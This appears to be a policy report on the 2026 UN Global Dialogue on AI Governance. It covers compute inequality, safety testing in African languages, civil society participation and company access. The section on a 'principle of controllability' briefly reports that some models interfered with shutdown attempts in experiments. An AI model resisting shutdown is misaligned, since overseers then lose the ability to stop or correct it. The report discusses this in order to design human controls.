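The London think tank Chatham House suggests that countries form "compute coalitions" to share machines, infrastructure and expertise. Its article *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) gives three examples. The European Union plans to expand its AI infrastructure. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. An African "AI factory" develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies.

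Sharing a large machine makes economic sense because few small countries could keep one busy all year on their own. Five neighbours could put it where electricity is cheap and reliable, divide the running costs and negotiate a better price for the chips. Charging in local currency also helps, since a start-up that earns Kenyan shillings but rents compute in dollars pays more whenever the shilling falls.

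Katharina Frey, who runs the International Computation and AI Network, told the session about African researchers who were developing weather forecasts for farmers but lacked enough compute. Her network connected them with Swiss supercomputing centres, which worked with them on the research. The civil society networks' proposed public compute facility would apply a similar idea on a larger scale, with research centres in many countries and a central hub to coordinate them.

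Coalitions would still have to decide who gets to use the machine first and what happens if the host country's government changes its mind. The African researchers in the Swiss arrangement also rely on Switzerland's continued goodwill, but they get the compute without buying a machine.

Pooling computing power also does not remove the dependence on American chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could block chip exports to foreign projects that threatened its lead. Even a coalition as rich as the EU is far behind, as all its supercomputers in the 2025 dataset together had a quarter of the capacity of Colossus. Chatham House accepts that such cooperation cannot counter American and Chinese dominance, but sees it as a way for other countries to strengthen their position.

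### Do poorer countries need compute most?

Lesotho's representative disagreed with the emphasis on chips. He said that most people would name compute as the main barrier, but his government had found data to be a bigger one, followed by skills. Much government information is in scattered files that no AI system can easily use. He argued that once a country has usable data and trained people, demand for AI will grow and "will make compute available".

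He also described more basic problems in Lesotho, where mobile networks reach the whole country but only half the people have internet access, and some walk long distances to charge a phone. El Salvador's government gave laptops to schoolchildren in mountain areas with poor connections, and Vice President Félix Ulloa said some of them played solitaire because they could not get online. Advanced chips would be just as hard to use without reliable power.

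But training does not change who owns the infrastructure, and skills can also be wasted without compute. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the Panel, said African countries must expect some of the researchers they train to leave, and need to create opportunities for serious research at home. A Philippine organisation that had trained more than 400,000 people said local governments had staff who understood AI but no budget to employ them in that work.

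Egypt's representative gave the most convincing answer, which was that countries should plan finance, skills and market access together because a gap in one makes the others worse. He also proposed judging a programme by whether it leads to real participation, such as paid work, and not by how many certificates it issues. By that test, a modest amount of rented compute for a university with good data and a research team would be worth more than a national data centre that lacks both.

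Renting has another advantage, because AI hardware ages quickly. The performance of the leading supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country that bought the most powerful machine in the world would have about 1% of the leader's performance after five years:

1 ÷ 2.5⁵ ≈ 1%

A university could still use the old machine for many projects. But a country that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep buying new machines, and a single grant from a voluntary fund would not pay for them.

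### Access without control

Renting compute or using a foreign model can increase a country's dependence. Ulloa said that El Salvador's public schools use Google Classroom every day, that Elon Musk's company xAI provides a free AI tutor for each pupil, and that Musk's satellite service, Starlink, has connected the remote areas. Pupils got these tools years before El Salvador could have built its own. But a school system that relies on two foreign suppliers has little bargaining power if one of them changes its terms.

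Models that anyone can download reduce this risk because the developer cannot take them back and sensitive data can stay in the country. They still need hardware to run on, and the civil society networks noted that even open-source models often depend on privately owned infrastructure. Peru's representative warned that countries without capable institutions would gain access to open models but still lag in using them. The Panel added that users can remove the safeguards from these models.

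Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, thought countries could not avoid depending on foreign suppliers, since they do so in every industry. She said they need the power to manage this dependence on their own terms. She asked for local testing tools that people without technical training can use, so communities can check whether a system suits their needs.

This is a more achievable goal than self-sufficiency, and some steps toward it cost little. Before signing a contract, a government can ask for the right to test the system in its own languages, move its data to another supplier and receive notice before the service changes. A small country may have trouble getting a large company to agree, but even countries that own no chips could improve their chances by negotiating together.

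## Did the safety agenda overlook harms in Africa?

Three weeks after the Dialogue, Liz Orembo argued in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that international work on AI safety concentrates on what powerful models might do and misses the harm that ordinary AI systems already cause in Africa. Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Delegates in Geneva discussed more of these harms than she acknowledged, but a gap remains in how governments test AI systems and decide they are safe.

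### A safety session about compatible rules

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI also had to cover the interoperability of countries' rules, and this second theme dominated the discussion.

A facilitator from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, opened by comparing AI rules to electrical sockets. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but travellers can charge their phones with adapters. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the moderator asked the first panel which existing frameworks countries could build on, where a lack of common rules was causing problems, and how to make rules compatible from the start. None of these questions was about which dangers the rules should cover.

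Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, explained why incompatible rules are a safety problem. A developer can move to a country with weak oversight. When an AI system built in one country harms someone in another, it may be unclear which law applies. Poorer countries may also have to adopt a larger power's rules even if those rules suit them poorly.

The scientists talked more about testing. Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a Turkish member of the Panel, repeated its warning that companies mostly test their own systems. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member, explained that benchmark scores are not enough for AI agents because users give them new instructions, tools and data after release, so evaluators also need evidence from real use. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report gave the gravest warnings, saying that AI may make it easier to carry out attacks with biological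 weapons and that autonomous agents are becoming harder to oversee and correct. Orembo writes that scientists also warned about models that deceive people. The Panel gave that warning in its Preliminary Report, but it does not appear in the transcript of this session.

Pakistan's delegate came closest to challenging the session's premise. The delegate said a few states and companies were setting the benchmarks for trustworthy AI, although safety also depends on language, culture and local conditions. Pakistan wanted countries to develop safety norms as equals at the UN. It also wanted poorer countries to be able to check companies' assurances for themselves, arguing that a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess.

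South Africa's delegate said the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima process (a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI) had created a useful baseline, but that AI had changed a lot since. The delegate also worried that countries pursuing digital sovereignty could end up with incompatible rules. According to Orembo, South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.

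Leonardo Cervera Navas, of the authority that supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, wanted more uniform rules than most speakers did. He compared AI to civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York, and proposed a basic set of safety and ethical rules for the whole world.

His comparison also supports Pakistan's argument. Flying is safe partly because national authorities inspect aircraft and airlines, and the UN's aviation agency audits those authorities. The EU bans many airlines based in some African countries because it does not trust the local regulators to enforce the rules. Common rules for AI would also need inspectors, which most countries lack.

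The EU's official statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), was more cautious. In it, Roberto Viola of the European Commission said the political debate on AI was outpacing the evidence, and that governments were making decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He described risks to children, power grids, the financial system and the income of artists and journalists, and called for countries to share information quickly when frontier models gain new abilities. Viola said the EU would share its experience of regulation and was willing to learn from others, but he did not offer to help other countries test AI systems.

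### Costa Rica's plan for 2027

The most specific proposal came from Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-led the session and who had argued there that countries with the most compute also shape the evidence on safety. She proposed "minimum viable interoperability", which means the least that countries must have in common for one regulator to use another's evidence. She wanted progress on five items before the second Dialogue in May 2027, and early work on a sixth:

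- **Shared terminology.** Regulators would agree on what their main terms mean. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys gave the example of "transparency". In international standards it means that people can explain a model's behaviour, he said, while under the EU's AI Act it means that a company can produce logs and other evidence. Infosys tried to match such rules automatically with AI, but found that this worked only at a general level.
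- **Comparable risk classifications.** A regulator could see how another country's "high-risk" category relates to its own. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators currently mean the same thing by the term, so one model can be high-risk in one country and lightly regulated in the next.
- **Consistent documentation.** Developers would describe their systems in a similar way everywhere, which could include the origin of the training data. Latvia's delegate said that people collecting data for an open European model had to remove millions of articles from a disinformation network, and that there was no channel for warning other developers.
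- **Interoperable incident reporting.** Regulators would record failures in compatible formats, so that a hospital in one country could learn from an accident in another. Several organisations already track AI incidents, but reporting is mostly voluntary.
- **Multilingual evaluation.** Testers would check systems in many more languages, including Indigenous and Creole ones, because models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text.
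- **Paths to mutual recognition.** In time, countries would accept each other's tests, audits and certificates. This would save the most work, but it also requires the most trust.

Countries could do all of this without having identical laws. Bogantes Zamora pointed out that 5G networks covered 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 but only 12% in Africa. She said rules written for countries with fast connections and specialist regulators would increase inequality, so each country should carry out the plan at a pace it can manage.

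Ten months is enough time to write a glossary and a common form. Japan has already compared the Hiroshima code with a framework from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Japan's adviser Yoichi Iida said the two had far more similarities than differences. Incident reporting will be harder because companies have an interest in keeping failures quiet. A more basic problem is that nobody is responsible for the plan. Bogantes Zamora did not say who should write the definitions, and the Dialogue cannot assign the work to anyone.

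### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo's main objection is that countries can make their safety rules compatible without agreeing on what safety is. She distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceive people, aid a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how and where people use a system. Her examples are credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation tool that nobody has tested in the patient's language.

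A model can pass every test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and still cause other kinds of harm. Suppose a lender uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The system rejects a market trader who has always repaid her debts in cash, along with thousands of others like her, because they have no bank records. The tests would not detect this, because the model is doing what its developer designed it to do.

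Orembo also argues that many safety measures work only where other institutions are strong. She lists courts, data protection authorities, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press that can expose failures. If a company publishes a report showing that its system rejects too many women, nothing will change unless a journalist, regulator or court has the time and power to write about it, investigate or order compensation.

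International standards could therefore make things worse. If the countries that write them count only model risks, other countries will copy the omission. A ministry that receives a certified system may also see less reason to test it locally. This matters most for mutual recognition, where a country accepts a certificate issued elsewhere, which is the last item in Costa Rica's plan. But the objection holds only if certificates replace local tests. A ministry that would never have run its own tests loses nothing by accepting foreign certificates, and may gain some protection.

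### When "antibiotics" became "insecticides"

A medical example from the Preliminary Report shows how the two kinds of risk can overlap. The United Nations Panel wrote that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides".

The example comes from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They tested Google Translate because it is public and doctors are known to use it with patients. They had it translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. For each language, half the sentences came from World Health Organization documents and half from the discharge notes of a Boston hospital.

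To find many different kinds of error, the researchers first translated sentences into each language and back into English, and measured how much the result differed from the original. They then chose sentences with large, medium and small differences, taking into account how many medical terms each contained. Native speakers judged whether the translations kept the meaning and how dangerous any error would be to a patient, on a scale from insignificant to life-threatening. A doctor who spoke both languages checked their judgements.

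| English term | Target language | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Tigrinya | Insecticide |
| Smallpox | Tigrinya | Syphilis |
| Gonorrhoea | Tigrinya | Diabetes |
| Diarrhoea | Tigrinya | Vomiting |
| Blood count | Amharic | Blood pressure |
| Incision | Amharic | Ankle |

In both languages, more than 17% of the mistranslations in the discharge notes could have put a patient at high clinical risk. The discharge notes produced more harmful errors than the general health documents. The software consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. One patient's note said that the hospital had given them antibiotics through a drip and was sending them home with antibiotics to swallow, and the translation changed both to insecticide. A patient might refuse the medicine or look for insecticide.

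Omissions could be just as dangerous. One translation left out the name of the antibiotic amoxicillin but kept the dose. Another turned an instruction not to put any weight on an injured limb into an instruction to do so. The software also changed pounds to kilograms without converting the number, so a patient who should have reported a weight change of 5 pounds would wait until it reached 5 kilograms (11 pounds).

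These percentages do not measure how often Google Translate makes dangerous mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately selected a wide range of errors. They also did not follow patients, so the study does not measure how many people such errors have harmed.

The case doesn't fit neatly into either of Orembo's categories. The mistake is a software fault that better Tigrinya training data might correct. But whether it hurts anyone depends on the clinic, because a doctor who speaks only English would miss an error that a Tigrinya-speaking nurse would notice at once. Since the discharge notes came from Boston, the same error could harm an Eritrean patient in the United States. American hospitals that receive federal money must offer interpreters, but Nigatu and colleagues note that they are often unavailable for less common languages.

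The researchers also tried two quick remedies, rephrasing the English sentence and translating through a related language, but neither reduced the danger when the underlying translation was poor. More recent models have had similar problems. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Google's Gemini translated a phrase in Dinka, a language of South Sudan, as "What is the name you have been given in the *sugar*?" The phrase meant "with your history of diabetes". Current models may do better, but a clinic can't rely on them until someone has tested them in its patients' languages.

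### How much of the criticism holds up?

Orembo's account of the Dialogue leaves out a good deal. Brazil told the safety session that humans must keep final control over decisions affected by AI, especially those about credit, jobs, healthcare and public services. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group, said that the most widespread harm was already happening, through faked war scenes, cloned voices and sexual images of women and girls. His group had found that tools for detecting deepfakes work least well for the people most at risk. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, proposed that incident reports record who was harmed as well as which model was involved. Otherwise, she said, nobody will be able to compensate the victims later.

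Delegates in the human rights session next door discussed several of the same subjects. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, called for strong oversight of automated systems. IDLO, an intergovernmental body that promotes the rule of law, spoke about courts and access to justice (*United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act is another exception to her description of the safety agenda. It regulates many systems by their use, and treats credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits as high-risk. However, it was written for countries with the strong regulators and courts that Orembo says are often missing elsewhere.

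The Panel agreed with her on the main technical point. It concluded that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, not just the model. It also said that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted and tested them for the local language and culture.

Model risks also threaten African countries. If an AI system finds a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, an attacker can exploit it in Lagos as easily as in London, and a hospital with few technical staff will probably take longer to install the fix. An engineered disease would cross borders too. Weak institutions make both model risks and deployment risks more dangerous, so African governments have good reasons to care about both.

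The safeguards in AI models may also work less well in Africa. The Panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A developer might also train a model to refuse help with bank fraud but overlook a mobile-money scam in an East African language. The Panel's broader claim, that the Global South is especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI, has weaker support. The Panel's source is a dataset of stereotypes in different languages, which has little to do with a country's ability to resist an attack.

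Some African researchers already treat the two kinds of risk together. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun et al., 2025) covers election deepfakes and other deliberate misuse alongside job losses, dependence on foreign companies and a shortage of compute. This is better than choosing between the two, because a government that ignored model risks because they seemed like a rich country's concern would leave its hospitals and banks exposed.

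Even so, Orembo is right about who shapes the tests. None of the ten panellists in the safety session represented an African government or institution, although Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, moderated the second panel. She warned against a form of interoperability that exports powerful countries' assumptions and priorities. South Africa and Ethiopia were the only African governments to speak from the floor, and neither described a particular system that had harmed its citizens. Botswana and Togo were on the speakers' list, but nobody came forward when the chairs called them.

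The Geneva programme separated safety from human rights. Government testing bodies make a similar division, concentrating on dangerous capabilities and leaving discrimination and faulty welfare decisions largely to other regulators. That makes sense in a country with a financial regulator and a data protection authority, but other countries may have no other body to deal with these harms.

Poor records make this gap hard to see. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the session that forecasters can check an AI weather forecast against what happened only if they have measurements from the ground. Similarly, if a clinic does not record which patients received machine-translated instructions, nobody can connect a later death to a mistranslated word, and the case will never reach an international incident database.

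One modest solution would be to limit a safety certificate to the languages, uses and groups of people that the testers covered, and to list them on it. A ministry in Ethiopia would then know that a model had passed tests in English and French but had not been tested in Tigrinya.

### Who would test AI systems in Africa?

Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the 55-member African Union. It would pool scarce experts, test imported systems in African languages and work with civil society groups, which often learn of harms before officials do. Before the Dialogue, Segun and colleagues had called for an African AI safety institute and for tests in more than 25 African languages. The Panel also suggested national and regional safety institutes to build governments' capacity.

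AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, usually with access that companies grant voluntarily. Kenya has belonged to their international network since governments launched it in November 2024. Britain chairs the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Membership lets Kenya take part in discussions about methods, but as Orembo points out, the country still needs the technical capacity to test frontier models itself. Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute.

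The network has done some of the language testing that critics want. Lu described a joint exercise in which member countries tested language models in different languages with a common method and then compared results. Kenya took part, and Swahili was one of the ten languages. But the testers mainly checked whether the models kept to their safeguards, for example by refusing to help with a crime. A model could do well on such a test and still mistranslate a prescription.

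Kenya's Communications Authority has also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI products under a regulator's supervision. This is closer to what Orembo wants, because the regulator can see how a product works with real users. Gill suggested linking sandboxes in different countries so they could run joint trials and share results. A Kenyan trial of a Swahili health chatbot could then be useful in Tanzania, for example. But a sandbox covers only the products that enter it, and a ministry or hospital can start using a foreign chatbot that hasn't been tested in one.

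Most of the other African projects that speakers mentioned aim to build or use AI. Ethiopia has an AI institute and plans an AI university. Engineers in Rwanda are building one of the continent's first sovereign AI facilities. Britain's AI for Development programme supports 13 AI labs and aims to produce tools in more than 40 African languages. These projects can train future testers, but a lab that develops a translation tool should not be the only judge of its safety.

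Some of the most useful tests would be fairly cheap. Nigatu and colleagues did not need a supercomputer or Google's permission, and they took half their sentences from AfriDOC-MT, an existing collection of 334 health documents in five African languages. A university could repeat the exercise in Hausa or Somali without waiting for the African Union to create an institute.

A regional institute would be more valuable for tests that one university can't run alone, such as tests for cyberattacks. A company might refuse one small country special access to a model but grant it to an institute that represents dozens of possible customers. The institute could also keep some of its test questions secret so developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

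Orembo does not explain how the institute would get the steady funding it would need. If the money came mainly from foreign governments or technology companies, they could influence which systems the institute tested. The institute would also have to choose among Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Starting with the most widely spoken ones would help the most people, but would leave out many of the communities that AI serves worst.

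An institute's findings would also matter only if someone acted on them, a problem Orembo identified in other safety measures. The institute could show that a translation tool confuses antibiotics with insecticides, but it could not stop a clinic in another country from using the tool. National authorities would have to do that, and using their own purchasing may be quickest. A health ministry would not need a new law or a stronger court to refuse to buy any translation system that had not passed a test in its patients' languages.

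## How far were civil society and companies heard?

Organisations outside government got a fair share of speaking time in some Geneva sessions, but they had few direct exchanges with governments and could not tell what influence their proposals had. Microsoft's president gave a main speech. Several other leading AI developers had better access to heads of government at other meetings that summer.

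### How people outside government could take part

Nobody could attend as a private individual. United Nations registration rules required people from companies, universities and campaign groups to upload an identity document and a signed nomination letter from their organisation, and the organisers reviewed each request. Someone who had lost welfare payments because of an algorithm could watch the webcast but needed an organisation's nomination to attend.

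Organisations could also contribute before the Dialogue. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked in its written submission for less focus on "AI safety" and more on harms that people in the Global South already experience. Other groups spoke at an informal consultation on 18 March.

People from outside government had the most influence as co-leads of the thematic sessions, because co-leads helped design the sessions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the organisers wanted "senior experts" for this role. Only four people were given the role, one of them from a company. There were also side events, but some of Monday's began at 1:30 p.m., 15 minutes before the plenary for non-governmental speakers was due to end.

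Travel was another barrier. Linda Bonyo, the Kenyan lawyer who co-led the human-rights session, said an AI worker had missed it because they had no visa, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. She later said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 on the trip, and that 51% of the year's AI governance talks had been in Geneva. She gave no source for the first figure and could not remember who had produced the second, so neither is reliable. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said the organisers had tried to pay for some people's travel. The next session is in New York, so delegates will need American visas.

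### Who got to speak

Governments had three and a half hours of plenary time for their own statements. Other participants had about an hour on Monday, which they shared with a minister and a senior UN official. The co-chairs let five people who raised their hands speak for three minutes each. One of them, Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth-led non-profit, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand up, and counted 10 or 15 people. She complained that governments were regulating young people's use of technology instead of regulating the power of technology companies.

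Speakers from outside government got a better hearing in the human-rights session, where the chairs alternated between them and government speakers. The chairs also alternated in the final plenary, as recorded in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

| Speakers from the floor | Human-rights session | Final plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 6 | 5 |
| Campaign groups, companies, universities and other organisations | 9 | 3 |
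| UN and intergovernmental bodies | 4 | 1 |

Alternating still favours governments, because 163 delegations get as many turns as more than 1,000 organisations. But governments also lost speaking time. The microphones switched off automatically, which cut short both South Korea's ambassador and a speaker from Universal Music. On Tuesday the co-chairs ended the governments' plenary with an apology to those still waiting to speak.

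Two governments and three other organisations did not come forward when the chairs of the human-rights session called them. Poor communication may partly explain this. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the organisers to tell people explicitly when they were on the speakers' list.

The coalitions also complained that governments and other participants had few chances to engage with each other directly. The transcript of the human-rights session supports this complaint. Most speakers from the floor gave a prepared statement, and no government replied to a campaign group's criticism.

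### What companies said

Brad Smith of Microsoft told the final plenary that AI had "raced forward" over the past year and that governance had not kept pace. He said the risks were already growing in cybersecurity and would grow in biology. Like Guterres, he opposed a patchwork of national rules. Compatible rules would also suit Microsoft, which sells worldwide. Smith did not offer outside testers more access to the company's systems or accept any new duty.

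The vice president of KT, a South Korean telecoms company, said that KT tests its AI models and agents for risks to human rights, and that a board of executives reviews each AI product before release. But companies define risk differently, which causes problems when their agents work together. For example, an agent that protects a child's personal data might pass the task to another company's agent that does not. KT wanted a common standard based on the UN human rights office's work on classifying AI risks.

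Universal Music wanted artists to control whether developers train AI on their work, and to know when they have done so.

One of the few real exchanges was about who owns AI systems. A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation asked how a health ministry could keep running an AI model after the grant that paid for it ended. The founder of Amini AI, which builds systems for governments in the Global South, described the company's work in Barbados. It keeps government records in the country, trains local staff and hands over each part of the system once they can run it, usually within two to three years.

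OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not seem to have given plenary speeches. Delegates heard about the leading developers from other people, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn said that these companies were openly using AI to speed up AI development, and that their leaders wanted to slow down but felt unable to because of commercial and geopolitical pressure. Nobody from those companies was on his panel to confirm this or explain what kind of agreement would let them slow down.

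### The session on human rights and oversight

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked why governments were still debating whether to regulate AI. His office holds that international human rights law already applies to AI, so governments can build on existing duties to protect privacy, prevent discrimination and give people access to justice. He called for strong data protection and assessments of how AI systems affect human rights.

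Türk rejected the argument that regulation holds back innovation. He said people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards. The comparison is useful but imperfect. A medicine stays the same after approval, but a company can change a chatbot every week, so a single test before release would not be enough.

He also said that human oversight requires a named person with the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change or stop the system. This definition is more precise than Guterres's rule that humans must decide, and an inspector can check whether it is met.

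Several speakers proposed ways to hold companies and public bodies to account:

- Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, wanted companies to assess the risks to women and children before release, in every country where they sell a system. They would repeat the assessment whenever its abilities changed materially. She said companies now do this properly mainly in the European Union, where the law requires it.
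- Morocco's minister wanted public services that use several AI agents to record what each agent does and to name a person responsible for people's rights.
- The Tech Global Institute, a policy research group, wanted developers to publish failure rates by language, gender, disability and region.
- Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi, suggested that companies might have to show that their systems had not caused harm, since victims rarely have access to the evidence.

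The Netherlands described a measure it already has, a public register with about 1,500 algorithms from nearly 350 public bodies.

Speakers disagreed about how to protect children. Canada's ambassador described a proposed law that would keep under-16s off social media platforms until companies proved the platforms were safe, and would apply a similar test to chatbots. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that restricting children would not solve the problem, because they also have rights to information, education and participation. She wanted developers to build in safeguards instead. The two approaches could work together if companies had to add safeguards before admitting children. But a law that demanded proof of complete safety could become a permanent ban, because no test can prove that a chatbot is completely safe.

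Participants also disagreed about how much to rely on law. Austria told the final plenary that the world needed binding rules. South Korea already requires operators of high-impact AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but it favoured a mix of regulation and voluntary measures. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher who measures AI's energy use, suggested starting with transparency because resistance to regulation was strong.

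The organisers surveyed people as they entered the human-rights session. Respondents' top priority for the next two years was clear legal obligations and red lines. They thought AI developers should bear the most responsibility for what AI agents do, ahead of governments and the organisations that use the agents. People who chose to attend this session were probably more likely than other delegates to favour legal limits.

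Livingstone said that in many everyday settings, such as homes and schools, the evidence that AI violates human rights was much stronger than the evidence that it supports them. Dad argued that campaign groups often find new harms first, but that officials treat their records as anecdotes. Her organisation's helpline has documented more than 23,000 cases of online abuse in ten years. Officials can use such records to spot a new kind of abuse early, but not to measure how common it is, because the records cover only people who seek help.

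### What participants said afterwards

On 8 July, Kakkar's centre and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, met participants in Geneva. The Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) is a good record of the complaints raised there, but it doesn't identify who said what or how many agreed, so it is a poor measure of how widely people shared them.

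Participants did not understand how the organisers had chosen contributors or used their submissions. Several civil society groups said they had no chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The General Assembly had already fixed the themes, so the co-chairs could not set the whole agenda. But they could have published a list of the main proposals with a short reply to each, which would have shown groups whether anyone had considered their ideas.

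A related complaint was that inclusion was mostly symbolic. The people AI affects most, including those whose data developers use, were largely absent. Participants proposed a separate citizens' track and a published collection of cases for governments to use as evidence. Gaia Marcus, who runs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had told the final plenary that such evidence needs a clear way to reach decision-makers. Otherwise a community can describe a harm in detail without anyone having to respond.

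Participants called finance the biggest part of the AI divide for poorer countries and said that people discussed it too rarely. The second claim is too harsh on the Dialogue, where Bangladesh, Botswana and others had asked for money, but participants were right that the talks had not produced any. Bonyo said that many civil society groups no longer had the money to do this work, and that fewer of them had come.

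Participants also said that AI tools work poorly in many languages. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, acknowledged that language barriers had helped keep Indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups out of the meeting itself. She thought the regional consultations had worked especially well in this respect.

Participants in one group found the Dialogue's discussion of human rights weaker than they had hoped. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, counted the focus on human rights as a major success, but complained of a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose. Both views of the human-rights discussion are reasonable, since the subject had its own three-hour session but received uneven attention in the others.

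### Red lines and a "principle of controllability"

Many civil society groups came to Geneva wanting red lines, which Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes as clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The five coalitions' list included mass surveillance using faces or other biometric data, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

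Each ban would need a precise definition, someone to detect violations and a penalty. Participants at the 8 July meeting suggested starting with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is sensible because many countries already prohibit it. Manipulative design is harder to define, since advertisers and health campaigns both try to change people's behaviour. A ban on mass surveillance would be hard to enforce because the governments responsible for enforcing it may be the ones breaking it. For weapons, someone would have to test what a model can do before its release.

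Participants wanted a framework signed within a year. The Dialogue cannot adopt one, so willing governments would have to sign it separately. They would have some support from a non-binding 2024 General Assembly resolution, which a speaker from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law cited in the human-rights session.

The "principle of controllability" would require developers to design AI systems so that people can keep control of them. Participants argued that transparency is not enough, because a company can publish a full account of a system that nobody can stop. They did not set out detailed requirements, but a useful rule would probably need at least four:

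1. A person can stop the system at any time, including any tasks it has passed to other agents.
2. The system needs permission for serious actions, such as spending money or deleting files.
3. It keeps a record of its actions, so that people can find and reverse mistakes.
4. Independent testers check that these controls work even when stopping the system would prevent it from finishing its task.

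The fourth would be the hardest to meet, because in experiments some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The UN's scientific panel also found that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. A strict rule could therefore keep the most autonomous systems off the market until such methods exist, while a weak one might allow untested off switches. The rule would also have to place some duties on people who run downloaded models, because developers cannot switch those models off.

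### The companies' access elsewhere

AI companies also had access to governments outside the Dialogue. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to its G7 summit, where technology leaders had a working lunch with heads of government, according to Tanner and colleagues.

President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July, four days before the Dialogue. It has about 44 members, including leaders from Estonia, Iceland, Nigeria and Singapore and the heads of UN agencies. Its executives include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Smith of Microsoft. Tanner and colleagues mention no civil society members, but they do not give the full list.

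The Commission follows the model of an earlier ITU and UNESCO body on broadband. The Commission first met on 8 July, the same day as the Global Network Initiative's meeting, and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. It cannot make rules for AI, but it gives executives regular contact with national leaders. Some of the executives' companies sell chips and cloud services and could gain customers from the projects the Commission promotes. People without internet access would benefit from those projects too, but the companies' stake in them is a good reason to have independent members.

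The Commission itself has received little public criticism. At the Dialogue, a speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, urged UN agencies to learn from their work with civil society when they design "commissions and other fora". Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative said new commissions should follow the São Paulo guidelines, a set of principles for including different groups in decisions about technology. Neither named the AI for Good Commission.

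The main argument for giving companies this access is that they know things governments do not. Richardson reports that Katie Strickland, the American representative, said companies often understand AI development better than governments do. Critics of the Dialogue also wanted developers to take part. At the 8 July meeting, participants said that frontier AI companies often welcome outside pressure because it helps justify internal changes.

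This is a strong reason to invite developers, but inviting them does not require private meetings. If their executives had spoken in the human-rights session, Dad could have asked them why they assess risks more carefully in Brussels than in Pakistan. Hickok and colleagues also propose standard forms for companies to report security incidents, malfunctions and misuse to governments. If companies had to send these forms to every country where they operate, governments outside the G7 could get the same information as its members.

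## What did China offer, and how is the offer judged?

China offered poorer countries training, cooperation on open-source AI and membership of a new organisation in Shanghai. The number of training places is modest, and some may have been promised earlier. Chinese leaders did not name a budget or promise a specific amount of computing power. The free models that Chinese companies publish have probably helped poorer countries more so far than anything the government announced in July.

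### What the delegation said in Geneva

Li Lecheng, the industry minister who led China's delegation, spoke at the opening on 6 July. He said China had always supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to China Electronics News' *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), which drew on the ministry's own account. He offered to help other countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI technology and services. He also offered to cooperate on open-source AI and to help build a global system with widely accepted rules and technical standards.

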